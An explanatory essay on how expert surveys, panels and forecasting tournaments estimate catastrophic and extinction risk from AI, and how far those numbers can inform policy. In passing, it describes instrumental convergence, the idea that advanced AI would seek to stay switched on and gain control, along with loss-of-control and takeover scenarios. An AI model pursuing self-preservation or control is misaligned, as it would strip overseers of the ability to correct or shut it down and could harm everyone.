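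### From a list of names to a percentage

A survey's result can depend on its sampling frame, the list of people from which it draws its respondents. It can also depend on which of those people the researchers contact, who replies, exactly what they are asked and, where people answer in their own words, how the researchers categorise the answers.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups with different connections to AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run from University College London (UCL) with a broader scope and more open questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a Delphi panel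 of specialists in AI risk.

| Survey | Answers collected | People invited | Answers analysed | Result on extreme harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 549 people in four groups | 170 | Mean 18% chance of existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrives |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | About 20,000 authors in six venues | 2,778 | Median 5% chance of extinction or similar |
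| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 authors of preprints | 4,260 | 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | September–November 2025 | AI risk specialists, some self-nominated | 272 | Over 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks |

The last column holds four different quantities, so nobody should read down it as a trend.

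Müller and Bostrom's poll is old, but it shows how the choice of experts affects the answer because it asked four groups the same question. Respondents assumed that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24 per cent. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave it 18 per cent, the hundred most cited AI authors 8 per cent, and members of the Greek association for AI 6 per cent. The groups differed far less on timing, with median dates for an even chance of such machines all falling between 2040 and 2050.

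The most worried group also had the highest response rate. Sixty-five per cent of the AGI conference participants answered, compared with 29 per cent of the most cited authors and 10 per cent of the Greek researchers. The AGI group therefore supplied 72 of the 170 responses and pulled the overall average up to 18 per cent. The most cited authors and the Greek researchers together averaged about 7 per cent. Depending on which respondents are counted, the experts' average could be accurately reported as 7, 18 or 24 per cent.

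Some people refuse to answer a survey because they object to its subject. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-time critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They asked 28 people who had not replied to reconsider and got three more answers, far too few to tell whether the majority who did not reply thought differently from those who did.

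### Who replies

Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could reach who had published in the previous year in one of six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. They paid respondents and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 articles on AI from the preprint server arXiv, identified 165,226 authors and emailed a random selection, offering no payment. Their list included social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who only use it.

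Katja Grace, who leads the first survey, defends its methods in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the organisation that runs it. She contrasts its 15 per cent response rate with 4 per cent for UCL. The comparison favours her survey because her figure includes everyone who entered any answer, while the UCL figure includes only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, after they had set aside about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. UCL's own figure of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates were 14 per cent for Grace's survey and about 5 per cent for UCL's. Grace's rate is still considerably higher, but most of the people contacted for each survey did not respond.

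If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the estimates of risk would be too high. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this happened. Ninety-five per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the final page, so few people quit when extinction came up. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern, and their median estimate was also 5 per cent.

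If people who can barely remember considering the question give the same number as everybody else, it is hard to attribute the 5 per cent to a rush of enthusiasts. It is also harder to treat the figure as expert knowledge, because it may simply be what numerate people write down when something seems unlikely and they can't rule it out.

### What the extinction questions measured

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways. They asked nearly all respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent and the mean 9 per cent. Each respondent then got one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first set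 no date and no particular cause, the second named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third set a limit of 100 years.

The undated general version had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and 47 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. The gap between the median and the mean implies that a minority gave very high probabilities. A campaigner can therefore cite the mean to say that experts put the risk at one in six, while a sceptic can cite the median of the same answers to say that half of them put it at one in twenty or less.

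The loss-of-control version produced a higher median, 10 per cent, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two versions, and some may have read the second as asking what would happen *if* humans lost control.

Answers about timing varied even more with the wording of the question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply only by 2116. Quoting either date alone therefore hides the effect of the wording. Grace and colleagues also found that people who named a year for a given probability expected the first milestone in 17 years, while people who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34. They reported these inconsistencies prominently and pooled the answers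 from both formats.

The survey question was deliberately broad, covering disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace says it is unclear from the survey how much of the 5 per cent refers to everybody dying and how much to humanity surviving without control over its future. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction. Headlines about "the risk of extinction" therefore describe the result too narrowly.

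### Sorting worries into categories

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to avoid probabilities, so they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 written answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of these into 65 categories, which the team refined to 51. They then coded every answer, giving some two or three codes. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent. The paper's abstract presents this as only 3 per cent of researchers prioritising a danger that is prominent in media and policy.

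With 51 categories, almost every share is small. Bias got 4.5 per cent and privacy 4.0 per cent, and few people would conclude that AI researchers dismiss either. The shares also depend on how the categories are divided. An answer about rogue AI taking over counted as existential risk, but one about trusting high-stakes decisions to AI that might not share our interests counted as "alignment and control", which got 4.0 per cent. Safety researchers see the second problem as a main cause of the first. The two categories total 7.4 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in both. Adding the categories for disempowerment, unspecified safety fears and advanced AI gives at most 12 per cent, more than any single category.

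Broader categories would also enlarge the other worries. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so under any reasonable sorting, researchers worried more about how people use AI than about how AI itself behaves. The coding does affect whether fear of losing control looks like a fringe opinion or one held by a substantial minority.

Grace's respondents ranked the dangers in much the same order when they rated 11 scenarios for the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. More than 30 per cent said the same about each of the other scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. Researchers who can rate each danger separately express far more concern about a given danger than researchers who can name only one.

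### How a 5 per cent risk and a 3 per cent worry fit together

Reports often set the two headline numbers against each other, as if one had to be wrong. Imagine 100 researchers whose estimates of the chance of extinction or something similar are as follows: 30 say 1 per cent, 23 say 5 per cent, 15 say 10 per cent, 20 say 30 per cent and 12 say 60 per cent. The fiftieth and fifty-first in order both say 5 per cent, so that is the median. The mean is

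(30 × 1 + 23 × 5 + 15 × 10 + 20 × 30 + 12 × 60) / 100 = 16.15 per cent,

and 47 of the 100 say at least 10 per cent. These figures match what Grace and colleagues found for the general question.

Suppose the same 100 people are then asked what worries them most. Three of the 12 most pessimistic name extinction. The other nine name bad actors, whom they consider the most likely cause of a disaster, and the remaining 88 name harms they can already see, such as faked videos or lost jobs. The share naming existential risk is 3 per cent, though nobody has contradicted themselves. The second question records only each person's greatest worry, so a danger that everyone ranked second would not register, even if nobody thought it negligible.

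Researchers may not really hold both views, even though the two are consistent on paper. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, far more than most items on UCL's list would cause. Someone who believed the 5 per cent estimate and ranked dangers by expected deaths would always name extinction. Either most researchers, like most people, don't rank their worries that way, or they give the 5 per cent figure when asked but seldom act on it.

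O'Donovan and colleagues lean towards the second view. They object that asking researchers for probabilities assumes they have privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for anyone who thinks about risk in other terms. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues concede part of this in their own paper, where they describe their respondents as experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

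Grace replies that guesses are informative even when they are unreliable. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would reassure the public if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false. Governments also bet on the future whenever they regulate a technology or decline to, so if they refuse to estimate a risk, they still act on an unstated estimate. These arguments justify asking experts for estimates, but they don't justify using 5 per cent as an input to a cost-benefit calculation, and Grace herself recommends treating the figures as rough.

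Grace also addresses the suspicion that people write 5 per cent when they mean something tiny. In one experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that people who have a minuscule probability in mind would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that she knows of no other instance of the effect. Nobody has yet tried the same format on a large sample of AI researchers, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

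The UCL criticism seems mistaken on one point. Probabilities show uncertainty rather well when researchers publish the whole spread, but the habit of quoting only the median hides the variety. In Grace's survey, 64 per cent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely still gave at least 5 per cent to extremely bad ones. A question that lets respondents choose only one worry cannot record such mixed feelings.

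### Researchers and the public

UCL's comparison of researchers with the British public found that they differed mainly in how optimistic they were about AI. Eighty-seven per cent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, against 57 per cent of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. More than a third of the public expected AI to have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers. Both groups chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while researchers chose reduced social contact.

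The comparison is loose because the researchers were in 92 countries, while the members of the public all lived in one and had answered the year before. O'Donovan and colleagues checked their British respondents separately and found no substantial differences. In Grace's survey, 55 per cent of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, a view that is harder to defend when the public's answers overlap with those of researchers.

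O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other surveys. Bao and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them statistically by the pattern of their answers. The largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 people whom it classed as AI experts and found them more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

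UCL's respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 were available, so their 3 per cent does not measure opinion today. In Grace's surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, but the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. An old survey may therefore be a worse guide to when researchers expect advanced AI than to how dangerous they think it will be.

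### Who gets onto an expert panel

The Delphi study has the most recent answers and the most alarming headline finding. Its panel gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5 per cent.

"Catastrophe" here includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a global loss of privacy or "authoritarian lock-in", so the panel's predictions in 18 areas are not necessarily predictions of extinction or mass death. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the harms already cost more than that each year.

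The study warns against combining the figures into a total chance of catastrophe, because the panel never estimated one and the risks probably overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. If they all stemmed from the same few events, it could be as low as 10 per cent.

The entry rules, which required professional work or publications on AI risk, help explain why the panel was worried. A distinguished machine-learning researcher who has never worked on AI risk because they think the dangers are exaggerated would not qualify. The organisers had a sensible reason for the rules, since telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than other experts.

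The organisers invited 826 people, drawn from their own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel joined through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, and no response rate exists for them. Members rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so 34 people rated environmental harm, one of five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with practical countermeasures. Between rounds, members saw one another's ratings and reasons, which helps to clear up misunderstandings but makes the final agreement less independent.

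Of the 211 panel members whose region the study records, 167 lived in North America or Europe, 17 in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Where experts live affects which job losses or poorly served languages they notice much more than it affects their assessment of whether malware works. Nine members came from frontier AI companies. Including more would have given the panel better information about dangerous capabilities, but also more members with a financial interest in the answer.

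The other frames also have gaps, so choosing a frame means deciding which knowledge counts. Grace's leaves out ethicists and lawyers who don't publish in machine-learning venues, and lab staff who don't publish at all. UCL's reaches more disciplines, but 77 per cent of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only in English.

### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

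Risk specialists sometimes argue that their judgement deserves more weight because other AI researchers don't know the arguments about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested that familiarity among 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the case that advanced AI could be dangerous by default.

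Respondents who knew the term were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism therefore comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. If so, surveys of AI researchers in general partly reflect the views of people who have not yet heard the arguments for taking these risks seriously.

Selection could produce the same pattern if people who already fear advanced AI go into safety research and learn its vocabulary there. Only about 9 per cent of Field's sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that also funded the study. They agreed much less than the other respondents that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

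A rough calculation shows how much this small group could do. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. From the published averages, being a safety researcher correlates with the same opinion at about −0.42. If it correlates with knowing the term about as strongly, at 0.42, then the group difference by itself would produce a correlation of

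0.42 × (−0.42) ≈ −0.18,

even if familiarity made no difference at all among academics or among engineers. The second 0.42 is an assumption, but a modest one for a term that safety researchers use routinely. Most of Field's correlation could then come from roughly ten people.

Experts can accept an idea without knowing its name. Although 63 per cent were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The safety researchers, for their part, knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning concepts.

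If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading the arguments should make them less sceptical. Field gave participants one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and they were divided among the four texts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

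Kestin and Soares found larger shifts at their Harvard event. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of the book under discussion, argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers can evidently be persuaded, but a skilled advocate can persuade them of a false conclusion as well as a true one. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who did not.

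Grace's much larger sample supports the same conclusion. Researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as the rest, and those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or only somewhat higher numbers. If unfamiliarity made researchers sceptical, the first group's estimates should have been clearly lower. Unfamiliarity may explain why particular researchers dismiss the problem, but it explains the overall disagreement poorly. In Field's own survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, so the respondents did not divide neatly into the informed and the dismissive.

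## Forecasting records and probabilities of catastrophe as grounds for trust

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected and well-credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and where it would lead. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this disagreement raised the question of what "expert" meant. In a long-term study of political predictions, cited in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Tetlock found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. His later research drew attention to "superforecasters", people who predict unusually well whatever their profession. An official can trust such a person without asking about degrees or employers, because the evidence is a list of dated predictions and their outcomes.

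Computer programs can now earn trust in the same way. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests AI forecasters on 1,000 regularly updated questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026 AI systems equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In a Metaculus contest that summer, ten professionals finished just ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but Wilson (2026) calculated in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was far too small to be significant. Alexander adds that researchers do not yet know how fast this skill fades on less ordinary questions. The same uncertainty applies to human forecasters who give a probability of extinction.

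### Scoring a forecaster

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. For N yes-or-no questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose that Ana and Ben answer three questions about the coming year.

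| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ana's squared error | Ben | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model pass a certain maths test? | Yes | 80% | 0.040 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will parliament pass an AI law? | No | 30% | 0.090 | 60% | 0.360 |
| Will a lab release its next model by June? | Yes | 60% | 0.160 | 90% | 0.010 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.097 | | 0.124 |

Ben was closer on two of the three questions, but Ana has the better score because squaring the errors makes one large error count more than several small ones.

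Three questions are too few to show that Ana is the better forecaster. If every event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70 per cent has an average advantage of only 0.01 per question over one who always says 60. Luck typically moves the difference on each question by about 0.09, so the better forecaster needs roughly 230 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead.

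### Why an extinction forecast cannot earn a useful score

Suppose that Ana puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and Ben puts it at 10 per cent. If humanity survives, Ana scores 0.0001 and Ben 0.01, where lower is better. But Ana would probably score better even if Ben were right, since a 10 per cent risk leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival. An observer who began undecided between them should multiply the odds in Ben's favour by 0.90/0.99 if humanity survives. This lowers the odds by only 9 per cent after more than seventy years. If the risk is spread evenly, one uneventful year lowers them by about a tenth of 1 per cent.

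People therefore judge forecasters by their accuracy on near-term questions instead. This assumes that skill at predicting elections or test scores carries over to predicting extinction, and that a forecaster's misjudgment of very rare events would show up in their answers to ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. It summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

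In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) challenge the second assumption with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent and so may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to reliably rank the first forecaster higher. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors more severely. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias in practice.

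Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and chance differences between the sets outweigh the difference between the forecasters. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If the organisers chose only events with a true probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand would be enough. Given enough time, an organisation could therefore find out who exaggerates the probability of rare events in general, but this wouldn't show whether the same person exaggerates the risk from AI.

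### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to combine forecasting skill with subject knowledge was a tournament of superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. About half of the 169 participants came from each group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with people of their own type. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

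The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less.

The organisers paid people for persuading others and, because forecasts about 2100 could not yet be scored, also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Even so, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. If one side had simply lacked information, months of argument should have narrowed the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of models. One example was the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill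 everyone. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

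Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Scored as a yes-or-no question, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. Across this result and three language-model benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for superforecasters.

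The experts' better forecasts on AI do not necessarily show that they understood it better. Experts were further off than superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect rapid change in whatever field they study, and AI happened to change rapidly. The four AI results are also related, because one burst of progress in language models led to all of them.

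The organisers found no correlation between participants' near-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The tournament's scores therefore give an official no reason to prefer 3 per cent to 0.38 per cent, but they do weaken one argument for the lower figure. Before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the superforecasters' estimates deserved the most weight, if anyone's did, because forecasting experts usually outperform domain experts. The superforecasters did not outperform domain experts on the tournament's near-term questions, and they did worse on those about AI. They now have a reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk if they thought it low because they expected slow progress, but not if they expected powerful AI to be manageable.

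### The newer expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month so that it can compare forecasts with events sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a group of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered questions on AI in science in August and September 2025. Nearly 100 of them worked at policy think tanks, and only 63 were computer scientists.

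The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16 because the score does not depend on timing, but the announcement came about one year into the forecast's fifteen-year window.

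In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Since then, superforecasters have no longer been more conservative than experts about AI's progress, and they expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the same reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts do.

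The panel's record will be harder to assess on its most important question, which is whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups put the chance at 80 per cent. An outsider can check an Olympiad medal but would have to take the panel's word on AGI, so the experts would be judging their own forecast. Such questions also confuse readers. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its account of another question that depended on the panel's later judgement.

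### What sceptics and worriers got right

People who expect AI to be dangerous have a fairly good record on its near-term abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual figure was 40.7. They were also close on a test of AI research tasks, too high on a programming test and too low on a hacking test.

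The survey's respondents did less well on questions outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. But they expected 2 per cent of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. No comparable group of sceptics took the survey, so it can't show that worry improves accuracy. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than the rest.

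Famous individuals have often predicted AI advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. The site has no named author and selects the most prominent predictions, so the tally shows little about typical experts. Some of the misses may have been wrong only about timing, as AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

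Sceptics have more often been wrong about what AI could do at all. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and might be unsuited to forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close, and cites their solutions to open maths problems as one reason he changed his mind. Publicly changing one's mind in this way is a better sign of reliability than a record with no admitted mistakes.

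### Individual probabilities of doom

Researchers commonly call a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several recent estimates from current and former staff of AI labs, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes others.

| Who | Probability | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
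| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Field |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given | Klainerman |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years | Klainerman |
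| Toby Ord, philosopher, in 2020 | About 10% | Extinction from AI by 2100 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe from AI | Field |

The dates matter as much as the percentages. Spread evenly over the years each forecast covers, Hubinger's minimum is about 1 per cent a year and Williams's figure about 33 per cent. Williams's claim is also the most testable. If humanity survives three years without regulation or a slowdown, an observer should cut the odds that his 70 per cent is right, rather than a rival's 1 per cent, by about 70 per cent. Irving's figure has no date, so no number of uneventful years could clearly count against it.

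### Whether policy should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small ones. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so they regard the estimates as guesses that look more rigorous than they are. Officials then turn the numbers back into vague impressions, as when Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of 15 per cent as optimistic.

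They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They suspect that the estimates are too high, because worried people are more likely to take up AI forecasting and because some scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare events most heavily. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

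A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader asked why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

Officials can sometimes act without settling on a probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and the same approach works for a single rule. If a rule costs C and would prevent a fraction r of catastrophes that each cost L, it is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe exceeds C/(rL). Suppose a catastrophe costs 10,000 units. A testing requirement that costs 1 unit and prevents a tenth of catastrophes is worthwhile above 0.1 per cent. The tournament's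 superforecasters and AI experts both gave medians above that threshold, so both groups could support the requirement without resolving their dispute. A pause that costs 100 units and prevents half of catastrophes is worthwhile only above 2 per cent, which lies between the two groups' medians.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore persuasive against burdensome measures justified only by a disputed probability estimate. It is much weaker against precautions that impose little burden, some of which their rule would exclude because they have no benefit if the risk is negligible.

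A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence accepts more of their case than most replies do. Its author, who is very worried about AI, compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence so that people with different prejudices can agree on a verdict. The author suspects that loosening those standards would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI rules. But scientists can be slow to agree. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before they reached anything like a consensus, and AI may not leave that much time. The author proposes faster research into what AI systems do, which would give officials firmer evidence than anyone's p(doom).

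*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts on the grounds that they make people accountable, because the public can see who is consistently right about AI progress. This holds for dated predictions about progress but not for predictions of extinction, for the reasons above. Metaculus also has an interest in the practice.

### A mathematician's challenge

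Sergiu Klainerman, known for his work on the stability of black holes, published his essay in October 2026, a month after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He accepts that AI can prove important theorems but considers predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible. He says they rest on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. Existing systems can rewrite parts of their own software, but only towards goals and tests that people have set. He compares these systems to laboratory attempts to create life, which in seventy years have produced many of the components but never a self-sustaining cell. He also doubts that training can produce new concepts, asking "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?", because training improves a model against a fixed measure of error.

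Klainerman is right that improving components under human direction does not demonstrate a self-sustaining process, and that people who forecast an intelligence explosion should explain how it would work. The lab researchers' figures, as he cites them, come without such an explanation. His own authority is strongest on what counts as a new idea in mathematics, and his standard there, whether AI creates theories that other mathematicians build on, is useful. His essay discusses OpenAI's mass release of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October 2026, which included claimed work on the Riemann hypothesis. The release does not refute his argument that even if AI took over all theorem proving, mathematicians would still have to choose the questions and develop the concepts.

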